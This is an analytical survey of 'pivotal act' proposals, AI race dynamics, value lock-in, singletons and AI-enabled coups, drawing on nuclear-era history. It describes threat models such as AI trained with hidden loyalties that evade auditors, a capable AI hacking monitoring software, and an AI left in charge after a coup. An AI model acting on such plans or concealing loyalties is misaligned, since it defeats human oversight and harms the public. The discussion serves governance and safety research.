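A developer that pulled far ahead would still have rivals, who would keep their chips, staff and motivation and reach the same capabilities months or years later. A plan to go first therefore needs a way to stop them. In the version that safety researchers have argued over most, the leader performs a "pivotal act", which means using its AI for one very large task that leaves nobody else able to build a dangerous AI.

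### Where the idea comes from

The idea developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that Yudkowsky co-founded. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a 2025 essay by Wei Dai, a longtime critic of the institute, says that around 2013 MIRI had a more ambitious plan to build a world-altering AI that would act in humanity's interests. One commenter on the essay recalls that MIRI changed course around 2016 and began to aim for a limited AI that would only stabilise the world. Another disputes that MIRI's main plan was ever to build such systems itself.

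In its end-of-year fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) explained the newer thinking by reasoning backwards from the outcome it wanted. It argued that humanity needs a long stable period to work out what the best long-run future would be, because nobody yet knows, and anyone who rushed to lock one in would probably make catastrophic mistakes. First, someone has to end the "acute risk period", the decades in which AI might destroy everyone. That would require some new technology, and MIRI thought AGI was the most likely way to get one soon enough. The AGI would have to automate only a fairly small set of scientific and engineering tasks, but its developer would need tight security, trustworthy leadership and a big enough lead to spend a lot of time on safety work. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met these conditions.

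The pivotal act in this scheme gains time and leaves the big decisions for later, but it still has to be very large. Making the developer rich would not be enough, because it would still have competitors. A participant in MIRI's internal discussions remembers suggesting that an AI might simply earn billions of dollars, and being told that the act must be much bigger than that.

### Why the AI should do no more than the task requires

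In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning that no AI weak enough to be harmless could stop every other dangerous project. If people already knew how to stop these projects, they wouldn't have to wait for AI. They can't do it now because others, about as powerful as they are, don't want them to. He concludes that an AI able to overcome this opposition must be able to do things its makers could not have worked out for themselves, which makes it dangerous if anything goes wrong with it. He gives the example of a language model that posts scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, which would be safe and might improve public debate but would not stop a careless laboratory.

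The argument assumes that the opposition will not change. An AI with modest abilities might achieve a great deal without overpowering anyone if it changed what governments wanted or helped them check each other's compliance with a treaty. Yudkowsky considers this hopeless, for reasons that are more political than technical.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Minimality principle*, argues that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that would prevent the next AGI from destroying the world, because each addition to the first AGI's power adds some risk. He judges a plan's danger more by the thinking it requires of the AI than by how risky the actions look from outside. A drastic engineering project in one narrow field could therefore be safer than a gentle campaign to win over every government, since the campaign would need an AI that understands and manipulates people. The same principle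 applies to how the AI searches for solutions. Searching every field at once is more dangerous than keeping to a single field, so the AI's designers should make such broad searches rare and have humans approve each one.

Yudkowsky would not actually choose to burn all the world's graphics processors, because the machines sent to find and destroy them would have to work in many different surroundings, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align. MIRI clarified its appeal because readers might take "minimal" to mean that a weak system needs little safety work. It wanted developers both to make alignment their top priority and to keep the system's abilities to the bare minimum.

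The plan works only if an AI can be strong enough to stop every other project and still simple enough to align, and nobody has shown that such an AI is possible. Yudkowsky sets a low standard for success in *AGI Ruin*, where he writes that he would accept an AI that did the job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai argues that a small team could never know whether it had met even a low safety standard, because it could not find every hidden safety problem in time. A cautious team would therefore never launch its AI, which would make the plan pointless, and launching anyway would be reckless. He adds that most of the world would refuse consent if asked. A commenter on the essay grants nearly all of this but defends the plan as the least bad one available. The commenter argues that a large international project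 would also overlook hidden problems, and that if it waited for the world's approval, somebody else would build the AI first. This defence depends on the claim that every alternative is worse.

### The inference that Critch rejects

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thought that people were dismissing the alternatives too quickly. Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, published that April, examines an argument he had heard from dozens of people. Some were joking, but at least a dozen meant it. It runs as follows:

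1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

Critch accepts the first two statements, but in the second, about allowing other projects to continue, he would change "the group allows" to "the world allows." The original wording already assumes that the leading developer must be the one to act. Without that assumption, the third statement no longer follows. Someone may have to stop unsafe projects, but it need not be the company that has an AGI.

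The company can also start before it has an AGI, since it will probably develop other surprising abilities along the way. It can show these to influential outsiders who have no stake in the company and had thought such abilities impossible or harmless. For example, a laboratory whose model could break into well-defended computer networks might demonstrate this to officials under controlled conditions, years before any model could carry out something on the scale of a pivotal act. Critch expects that outsiders who have seen the evidence can start helping with regulation. The developers would contribute advice and technical work, without having to make every judgment themselves or impose the result by force at the last minute.

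The best reply to the essay came from a commenter, who said that people who favour pivotal acts have made no logical error. They have considered whether governments or the United Nations might do the job, and they don't believe either will. They picture a world much like that of 2022, in which a few people worry about extinction from AI and most organisations do not. Telling those few that the UN should do the job doesn't help if they can't get the UN to care. In the commenter's words, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." On this reading, the dispute is about whether institutions will act before the second or third developer arrives. The commenter agreed with Critch that advocating unilateral action does harm, and added that urging it on laboratories over which one has little influence might be worst of all.

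Another commenter suggested a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and someone who already ruled the world would need no superintelligence, but every realistic plan needs some of both. The more cooperation a plan can win, the less powerful its AI has to be. The same commenter thought that a shock such as a pandemic or a startling new model can change politicians' priorities without making them wiser. Somebody who had met the American drug regulators, lined up vaccine factories and designed emergency trials before COVID-19 would have found it much easier to get rapid approval. If that is right, Critch's demonstrations would work best when workable rules were already drafted.

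The second premise is also open to doubt, although both Critch and Yudkowsky accept it. A third commenter asked why a safe leader could not protect everyone, perhaps by producing vaccines against engineered viruses, threatening to shut down any AI that attacked people, and helping rivals reach compromises. The premise holds only if attack is so much easier than defence that a single unsafe project would be fatal even with a friendly, more advanced AI defending against it. The commenter acknowledged, however, that safety work takes time, so a careful leader might lose its advantage to someone less careful, and with it the ability to protect anyone.

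### Emergency tools, and who should hold them

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch supports what he calls Idea A, that humanity should develop ways to disable hardware quickly in an emergency, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. Tools that affect only hardware would be much better than explosives. He opposes Idea B, that AGI developers should be the ones planning to build such tools.

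One of his reasons is that invading other people's property is already frightening, and putting an AGI in charge makes it more so, since the AGI might be deceptive or misaligned in ways its makers had missed. He also thinks that merely intending to do this makes other developers afraid and more reckless.

A public agency with a legal mandate could shut down dangerous AI projects, and courts and voters could take that mandate away. A company that destroyed its competitors' machines in case they were careless would be committing crimes in every country it reached, and its own government might seize its AI that same day. However, a public agency would have no authority over an irresponsible project that belonged to a powerful state.

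### Spreading the change over many actors

In June 2022 Critch proposed an alternative in a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. A pivotal outcome is a change that puts humanity on a safer path. It is a pivotal act if one institution brings it about alone, and a pivotal process if many institutions each do part of the work.

Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and devices in many places can disable any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI agents. A single laboratory could impose this system on the world. Alternatively, one group of companies could design the devices, others could build them, and each state could decide whether to install them on its own territory. Critch asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that the result would be good enough, because he is writing about how the world gets there.

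Critch thinks the distributed route is safer because it changes the world piece by piece rather than all at once. If an early part works badly, people can stop or redesign the rest. He also thinks it is more practical, since it doesn't alarm everyone else or need a staff willing to break into other people's property. But every participant has to agree on what to build, who pays and who decides, and any of them can delay or refuse. Critch admits that this would be very difficult and does not predict that humanity will manage it.

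Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the immune system sounded less frightening than burning processors only because Critch had left out the details. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to a country that refused, and who would control the weapons used against it and whether they would stay friendly to the public. He wrote that he had chosen a blunt example to be honest about how frightening any such change would be. Other commenters asked whether a system based in the United States would strike inside China or Russia if a rogue AI seemed to be there. They also worried that the monitoring would be far too much work for humans, so complicated software would have to do it, and a capable AI might hack that software.

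Yudkowsky is right that the distributed version still involves force, since any worldwide ban on unsafe AI would have to be enforced against those who ignored it. But Critch's case depends on who authorises the force and whether anyone can stop it. On both counts, many governments acting under agreed rules would be better than one company acting in secret.

The main weakness of a distributed process is its slowness. The leader's rivals may be only months behind, and governments rarely agree on anything that fast. A process that began only after someone had built an AGI would be too late, so it would have to start years earlier, based on less dramatic evidence. MIRI's own position has moved in this direction. One defender of the institute, commenting on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, writes that it is still working on a pivotal act, which is now an international ban on AI. If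 a ban counts, a pivotal act no longer requires anyone to win the race.

### Whether the winner would use its advantage

Plans that rely on a winner need to specify what it would do next. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks advocates of an American race what the United States would tell its millions of AGIs to do if it built AGI a year or two before China. It would have perhaps a year of supremacy. China's leaders would see that AGI is possible, learn or steal much of what they need to know, declare a national emergency and set out to build their own.

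Gwern considers what America could do if it built AGI first. It could hack Chinese AI programmes on a massive scale, short of nuclear war. It could ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. It could share its AGI with China to buy it off. Or it could do nothing and enjoy a year of economic growth above 10% before China caught up. A government unwilling to do any of the first three will end up with the last and gain no lasting advantage. Relying on the AGIs to think of something doesn't help if the only workable ideas are ones the government has already ruled out. Gwern also questions who would carry out such plans, since the people who recommend the race will probably not be in office when it ends, and politicians tend to choose easier, temporary measures.

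Aschenbrenner and Amodei give a partial answer, which is to offer rivals a share of the benefits in exchange for giving up the contest. But if China refused, the United States would be left with the options on Gwern's list. An offer from a position of strength works best when the other side believes that refusing would bring something worse, so it still depends on what the winner is willing to do after a refusal.

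Gwern's argument doesn't apply to some plans. A country might race only to avoid being second, expecting to live alongside an equal rival afterwards, or it might hope to use a year of supremacy to build defences. Neither plan requires it to stop other projects, but the danger in Critch's second premise remains.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States has been in this position once before, when it was the only country with atomic bombs from August 1945 to August 1949. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a summary of a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, describes these four years as a chance to become an unchallengeable world government. America could have threatened or destroyed the Soviet bomb programme, or used its monopoly to create an international authority that nobody could defy.

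Many people favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting atomic weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history of early efforts to govern the bomb, name the generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among them. Some civilians agreed. The military analyst George Eliot wanted to give Moscow an ultimatum to accept international control or have its atomic facilities bombed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, a man of the left with pacifist sympathies, called on America to threaten war, and one listener remembered him arguing for an actual attack. The mathematician John von Neumann proposed bombing Moscow at once. Gwern considers this a workable way to keep the American nuclear monopoly, at least in theory, but thinks it was never going to happen.

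*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how a December 1947 report on the atomic tests at Bikini argued that America must be ready to attack before an enemy could do it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the report to the White House and agreed that President Truman should consider this change of strategy. Truman never adopted it, and wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." In 1950, the head of the Air Force removed General Orvil Anderson from command of the Air War College after Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview.

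Truman's scruples were only part of the reason. Zaidi and Dafoe also point to a public that was tired of war and wanted its soldiers home, and to officials who believed that alliances and economic aid could contain the Soviet Union. A strike would probably have started a general war, in which Soviet troops could have overrun Europe and parts of Asia. America had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949. A 1949 military study that Gentile discusses estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but would not break the population's will, and might even strengthen it. So, as some of its planners recognized, America did not have a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, even while it was the only nuclear power.

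American officials also thought they had more time than they did. Two of the government's senior science advisers warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. But General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile, and one war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, many policymakers were so confident that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. The first Soviet bomb surprised most of them. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that good intelligence about Soviet progress might have made war more likely.

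According to Dialogue Review, Bostrom gives three reasons why human organisations rarely exploit such an advantage: they are reluctant to gamble everything they have, they fear splits in their own ranks, and the deaths and expense would be appalling. He thinks AI could remove these restraints. A state that could disarm every other country without killing anyone would avoid the mass killing that was probably the strongest argument for holding back in the 1940s. But the first two restraints disappear only if the AI itself makes the decision, because a president, cabinet and generals may still quarrel, hesitate and worry about failure.

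### The Baruch Plan

America also tried the second option, an international authority. In March 1946 a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted a plan for a United Nations agency to own the world's fissionable material and carry out all dangerous atomic work. The United States would hand over its bombs and facilities in stages. Truman's representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a tougher version that June. As Zaidi and Dafoe describe it, the Baruch Plan would have abolished the veto in the UN Security Council on atomic matters and punished violators swiftly, possibly by atomic attack. It would have started with a survey of Soviet resources and let America keep its bombs until the end.

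Five days after Baruch spoke, by the usual chronology, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, the veto would stay, and each country would punish its own violators. In December the UN's atomic commission voted ten to none for the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, which was widely understood as a veto.

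The American and Soviet proposals each asked the other side to take the first risk. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium supplies, and that Baruch wanted them to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where to bomb. The Soviets also expected America and its allies to control any UN agency. Stalin was committed to building his own bomb anyway, and by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan.

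This is a difficulty for Critch's argument, because the whole world had seen a clear demonstration at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Radical proposals did become official policy within months, as he would predict, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree. It is also a difficulty for those who would win first and negotiate afterwards. Zaidi and Dafoe think international control might have succeeded in only a few circumstances. These include rough equality in both nuclear and conventional forces, which would have made a balanced bargain easier to find, and a successful American strike on the Soviet programme.

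They warn against relying too heavily on a single case, and AI differs from the bomb in ways that make both options harder. Private companies lead its development, knowledge of it is widespread, and inspectors would have more trouble verifying what a rival is doing. The world survived when the Soviet bomb ended the American monopoly, but people who believe in the pivotal act expect that a second AGI, if it were unaligned, would kill everyone.

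## What the winner could make permanent, and who would decide

An actor that had stopped every other AI project would still have to decide what kind of world should follow. Past conquerors made that decision too, but their arrangements didn't last, because their heirs wanted other things, officials and soldiers stopped obeying, subjects revolted, or a stronger neighbour invaded. Advanced AI might let a winner prevent all of these. If it did, who had won and whether anyone else had a say would matter far more than in the past.

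### How AI could make a regime last

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the fullest account of the mechanism. It starts with the problem of preserving an institution's goals. Each generation of judges reads the same constitution differently. The founders of an AI-run institution could instead store a complete AI system that held their values, for the institution to consult whenever a new situation made their instructions unclear.

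Digital copies don't age, and their owner can repair errors by comparing them. Suppose an institution keeps eleven copies, compares them once a year, and each copy has a 1% chance a year of becoming corrupted. The institution loses the true version only if at least six copies fail in the same year. If failures are independent, the chance of that is about one in two billion.

The regime must also enforce its goals. AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police, clerks and informers, and could read every message in the country. The rulers could test each system against simulated bribes and rebellions before giving it any power, and replace it with an earlier version if its behaviour began to drift. A ruler's death would not set off a succession struggle, because the software would keep running. Copies in many places would survive any local disaster, and if the regime already dominated the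 world, no other country would be strong enough to invade it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They claim only that this is technically possible, not that it is likely or desirable. Art, science, daily life and much else could still change, as long as the changes didn't affect the institution's goals.

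The argument depends on alignment. If the AI systems' goals differed slightly from what their makers intended, the institution would preserve the mistake. The argument also depends on failures being independent, as in the example of the eleven copies. A design flaw common to all eleven would go unnoticed, and a saboteur with access to all of them could change them together. Nobody knows how often shared failures would occur over centuries.

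Holden Karnofsky considered lock-in one of the weakest points in his series of essays arguing that this may be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on his blog Cold Takes, he admits that his main discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy" and was backed only by some informal notes by Riedel, not an in-depth technical report. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing detail, but its argument is based on how computers work, as there is no long-lived AI institution to study. Claims that lock-in could last trillions of years will stay speculative. Even a much shorter period would be bad enough, since a regime that lasted three centuries would rule about ten generations who had never agreed to it.

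### A single decision-maker

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent every internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. It could be a world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. Its inhabitants might live in very different ways and elect their leaders. A singleton also need not lock in its values, because a world republic could change its laws after every election.

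Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it could solve problems that independent powers cannot. Two countries may both prefer to avoid an arms race but still end up in one, whereas a single authority could forbid it. The main argument against is that if a singleton goes bad, so does the whole civilisation. In a divided world, a country with a ruinous economic system falls behind others, its people emigrate, and reformers can point to somewhere better. A bad singleton would have no outside competitors, and its people would have nowhere else to go. Bostrom suggests that a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it to reduce this danger.

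Nick Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He warned that creating one by force while others still have significant power could be costly and dangerous. He suggested that a singleton created before anyone had a decisive technological lead could distribute the benefits more fairly than one created by the winner.

An AI project could become a singleton without intending to, according to *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Someone has to write the document that tells an AI whom to obey, and the obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the final say on how to interpret unclear passages and whether to change the document. If an intelligence explosion then gave the project a decisive strategic advantage, the board would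 in effect govern the world. It could still give power back, for example by publishing its models or handing them to elected leaders, but it wouldn't have to.

All this assumes that the intelligence explosion is fast, long and concentrated in one project, and that no other actor restrains the leader in time. Forethought considers a private company the least likely to reach that position, because its government starts with much more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over once it looks too powerful. A government project would face no stronger power at home, but other countries might threaten war or withhold essential chipmaking equipment until it shared its models.

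### Taking power from inside the project

Even if a board or parliament controls a project at first, one person may end up in charge of it. Coup plotters have always needed many helpers, and people's reluctance to help is one of the best protections against coups. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could remove that protection.

The simplest way to keep power is to replace people with AI systems that are loyal to whoever heads the institution. Suppose a president equips the army with robots that follow presidential orders, lawful or not, and then refuses to leave office after losing an election. Some officers in an ordinary army would refuse to help, but an army that relies on these robots might have no officers whose refusal mattered.

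AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. Such a system would serve its users normally until it had a chance to advance the interests of whoever secretly trained it to do so. An insider at an AI company, such as an executive, might plant this loyalty in a model that does AI research. That model could pass it on to its successors, and within a few generations of models the army might be buying systems that were all loyal to that executive. If AI did most of the research, few humans would be close enough to the work to notice.

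A small group could also keep the strongest capabilities for itself. During an intelligence explosion, a company's internal models might be far ahead of anything it sold. Its chief executive could set hundreds of thousands of copies of these models to work on cyberattacks, propaganda and political strategy without involving any employee, while the police and the courts had only the older models. The group could also use this access to make other AI systems secretly loyal to it.

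Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards for each case:

- **Open loyalty to a leader:** Developers and governments should require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. Armies should buy AI from several suppliers, and no single person should direct enough military AI to seize power.
- **Hidden loyalty:** Independent teams should examine models, their training data and the code that trains them. Security should be strong enough to stop even senior executives from tampering with a model, and AI research systems should refuse to insert secret loyalties.
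- **Exclusive access:** Developers should share information about what their models can do and how they are using their computing power. They should also give several independent groups access to the capabilities themselves.

These measures would make a coup harder, but some are weaker than they look. A rule that AI must obey the law offers little protection when a president controls the courts or can cite an emergency statute. Auditors could miss a hidden loyalty that the model had been trained to conceal. Sharing capabilities widely gives spies more places to steal them from. An actor trying to win alone would have particular reasons to drop these safeguards, because it wants to keep its methods secret and its best models to itself.

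Plotters would also be at risk, because they would have to trust an AI with the takeover while excluding most of the people who might check its behaviour. If the AI had goals of its own, the coup could succeed but leave the AI in charge instead of them.

### The promise to let humanity decide

People who want to build advanced AI first for humanity's sake answer that they would not use their power to settle the future. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, gives the clearest version of this answer in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He agrees that a small part of humanity must not directly decide how the future goes. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration, but sees none, and thinks a committee would do the job badly. In his view, whoever is there at the time therefore has to prevent the catastrophe.

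Soares keeps the two stages of MIRI's 2017 appeal, in which someone first ends the acute danger and the big decisions come later. Soares says the winners should then hand those decisions to some healthy process that leaves room for moral growth, and should not lock in their own values or those of any company, nation or generation. Soares asks readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed their morals for all time 2,000 years ago.

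He is optimistic about the second stage, although he thinks by far the most likely outcome is that alignment fails and nobody reaches it. Once the danger had passed, humanity could take as long as it needed to decide its future. Alignment researchers have thought about how to hand over that decision and, in his view, have made real progress. He expects that a team with the unusual competence and sanity needed to align an AGI would also tend to be willing to give up control. He says that every serious alignment researcher he knows of wants to avoid deciding the future, and that they take egalitarianism and opposition to nationalism for granted.

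Soares is describing the researchers he knew in 2022. The people in control when a project succeeds may be executives, investors, generals or a president. It is also unclear whether the first team to succeed would show restraint, because it might have won by taking risks that more careful teams refused. Sincere people can also be wrong about how well they represent others. Soares guesses in a footnote that if an AI worked out what he would want after ideal reflection, the result would differ little, if at all, from doing the same for all of humanity. He may be right, but other people would have no way to check before the AI acted.

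It is also hard to hand over the decision without influencing the result. Someone must choose who takes part in the process, how they vote and what they may not change, and those choices partly determine the outcome. Forethought points out that if AI makes it possible to increase populations rapidly, including with digital citizens, a country could win every vote under one-person-one-vote by adding enough people. If each country had one vote, about a hundred small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Fixed shares of the vote avoid both problems but become less fair as populations change.

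Planners who sincerely oppose lock-in might still make an exception to prevent suffering. One commenter on Soares's essay strongly endorses its warning against lock-in, but worries that if the future stays free, people may use that freedom to torture others. The commenter dreads being offered a button that would end all suffering and also make the commenter's own ideas about a good life permanent.

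Critch gives reasons to doubt that staff would hold their leaders to the promise. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, he predicts that a team planning to shut down all its competitors would have to hire people who could tolerate hostility toward the outside world. As the team grew, its members would know each other less well, and a newcomer who questioned the plan might look like someone who would betray it. By the time the team had a powerful AI, many of those most inclined to object might have left or lost their colleagues' trust. The remaining members would feel pressure to act before competitors could defend themselves or shut the team down. Critch cites no case studies, but if he is right, dissent would be least effective once the team had a powerful AI, when it would matter most. If AI did most of the work, the leaders could also manage without the dissenters.

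The last difficulty is getting the winner to give up power. Soares would have the winner hand it over once the acute danger had passed, but the winner would judge when that was. It could always say that a hidden project might remain, or that the process wasn't ready. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to distrust the Baruch Plan, under which America would give up its bombs last.

Forethought suggests that a coalition run the first AGI project for a fixed number of years, under a binding agreement to renegotiate its governance afterwards. The precedent is Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that began under temporary rules. But no member of Intelsat could use its satellites to overpower the others if it disliked the new terms. An agreement to renegotiate the governance of a superintelligence project would bind its leaders only if some other party still had the power to enforce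 it.

Another commenter on Soares's essay therefore wanted states to agree on the terms before anyone deploys the AI. One of Soares's defenders objected that consensus-building takes decades, while only one to five years might separate AI that matches top scientists from AI that no scientist can match. The commenter replied that agreements can come sooner. Strategists had largely worked out the ideas behind nuclear deterrence by around 1960, and the superpowers turned them into an arms control agreement in 1972. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968, and countries signed it four years later. These agreements took roughly four to twelve years, which overlaps with the defender's estimate of one to five, so an agreement on AI might be possible if governments started early enough.

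### One project or several

If a winner's promises are so hard to enforce, it may be safer to have several projects that can watch one another. But each extra project adds a competitor to the race and another chance of an accident. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of losing control of its AI. With five independent projects, the chance that at least one loses control is about 23%.

The best-known plans for a single project are modeled on the Manhattan Project, although Gibbons argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The most thorough comparison of one project with several is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Hadshar and Davidson, who wrote it and later co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, call it a rough research note.

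A merger would end the race between Western companies. According to the note, this is a real but possibly modest gain, because teams within a single project might still compete and governments could restrain separate companies by regulation. Competition also sometimes helps safety, because it gives companies reason to examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and sell products that customers can trust.

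A single Western project could help or hurt the West in the race with China. Pooling Western chips might speed up the project and give it a longer lead, part of which it could use for a pause. But a large government programme might be slow and less inventive, and China might respond by merging its own projects, trying to steal the models or blockading Taiwan. Even with a long lead, pausing at the crucial moment would be hard if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China.

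It is also unclear whether a single project would be more secure. One project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but it would be a more attractive target, and attacks might start before its defences were ready. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would do more to protect models from weaker thieves than from China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive to steal them.

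Hadshar and Davidson worry most that a single project would concentrate power. Rival companies employ people who can recognise when a model is dangerous or secretly loyal to someone, and who have reason to expose it. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best systems, which gives the rest of society stronger tools. A single project would lack both pressures and would probably work more closely with the president. Its founders could limit its power by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, or by forbidding it to lobby or invest in the media, but a government could reverse these policies. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop the project from ignoring its checks and balances "once it has huge amounts of power", and they have seen no plan with a good enough answer. They tentatively conclude that centralisation is probably bad on balance, and are more confident that nobody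 should feel sure it would be good.

Their argument is persuasive as long as the competing projects stay fairly close together. If one company pulled far ahead during an intelligence explosion, the others could no longer check it, and the West would have a single private project. Forethought expects that the company's government would then hastily set up a public project without allies. The 2026 note argues that if a project did become a world government, it would be better for governments to have led it from the start, since companies have no experience of governing political power and a private AGI might answer to its chief executive. The note also favours including several countries, so that if one became authoritarian the others could resist. This doesn't quite contradict the earlier verdict, because the note's preference applies only if a project becomes a world government.

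More controversially, Forethought would limit control to a coalition of democracies. It doubts that the United States would accept a global vote, and cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military was a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, only 31% agreed. It adds that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it only about tenfold. This may be a sensible way to measure the diversity of moral views, but it is a much less convincing measure of consent, since most of the world's people would still have no vote.

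The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants public control for different reasons. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), he compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs cannot be trusted to hold. After readers took this as a call to rescue the companies, he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) that he wanted to expropriate them. He also objects that the companies are embedding themselves in the national security apparatus. Confiscation would remove their owners, but it could leave that apparatus in charge of the AI unless independent bodies shared control.

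None of these arrangements would reassure the countries left out. Forethought warns that the prospect of a world government they had no part in could lead them to steal the models, cut corners on safety or attack. Forethought proposes offering them a large share of the benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty, but would give authoritarian countries little formal power.

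## Why such plans alarm others before they succeed

The countries and companies left out of a unilateral plan can respond as soon as they hear of it, or even suspect it. Such a plan may take years, so it can change how rivals behave long before anyone has a superintelligence, even if it would never have worked.

### How seeking safety can look like seeking power

Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma. When one side takes steps to make itself safer, the other side feels less safe and responds in kind.

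Suppose American officials worry that China will build superintelligence first. They want a two-year lead, partly to have time to stop and fix safety problems. They therefore bring the leading companies into one project, build more data centres and block sales of advanced chips to China. Chinese officials notice the data centres and the blocked sales, but they can't see the motive. A lead long enough for a safe pause might also be long enough to disarm China, and even if they trust the current president, they know nothing about the next one. So they spend heavily on their own chips, hide their best research and try to steal American models. American officials take all this as proof that China was racing all along.

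Neither government has to want to rule the other for this dilemma to arise. It is milder when each side can tell defence from attack, since a country that builds bomb shelters worries its neighbours less than one that buys bombers. That distinction is hard to draw with AI, because a model that can find security flaws in its owner's software can usually find them in a rival's too. How long a rival thinks it has also matters. Anyone in Beijing who believes Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months could be decisive has reason to act before the other side gains that lead.

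At this stage, it matters more whether rivals believe such claims than whether the claims are true. Fearon may be right that nuclear weapons would still deter a superintelligent opponent, but Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make a government quick to fire in a crisis.

### Capabilities that are hard to count

Governments can roughly count missiles and aircraft, but AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it. They add that tests of what models can do are imprecise and often misleading. Two governments can therefore look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. One may also have secretly broken into the other's systems, and the victim would then enter a confrontation without knowing how weak it is. In the worst case, both sides go to war because both expect to win.

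Public estimates from 2026 already allow very different conclusions. President Trump said in September that America was leading China. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), an article from the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* that the Russian state agency Sputnik reprinted that month, cited a Stanford report that put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%. Raschka estimated that open-weight models lagged by about three months. These comparisons leave out unreleased models, which a worried government would most want to know about.

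A country can also bluff. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who argues that a country can fake advances in AI fairly easily. Others might then spend heavily to match advances that don't exist.

Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That would make them careless about safety, but also less likely to start a war to stop superintelligence from being built.

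### The German bomb and the missile gap

*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) describes two cases from the twentieth century as a warning to people who work on AI. In both, some of America's cleverest people joined a race against an opponent who was barely competing.

The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. But German scientists were the first to split a heavy nucleus, and Szilárd and other refugees feared that Hitler would soon have the only atomic bombs. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American effort. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941, and in its peak year the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of America's national income.

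In June 1942 Hitler decided against a programme like the Manhattan Project. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The factories also needed the workers and raw materials for other weapons, and Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist on the German project, couldn't guarantee that fission would not set the atmosphere on fire. The Americans achieved their first chain reaction six months later. Neither Japan nor the Soviet Union had a serious programme during the war, so the Manhattan Project had no real competitor for most of its existence.

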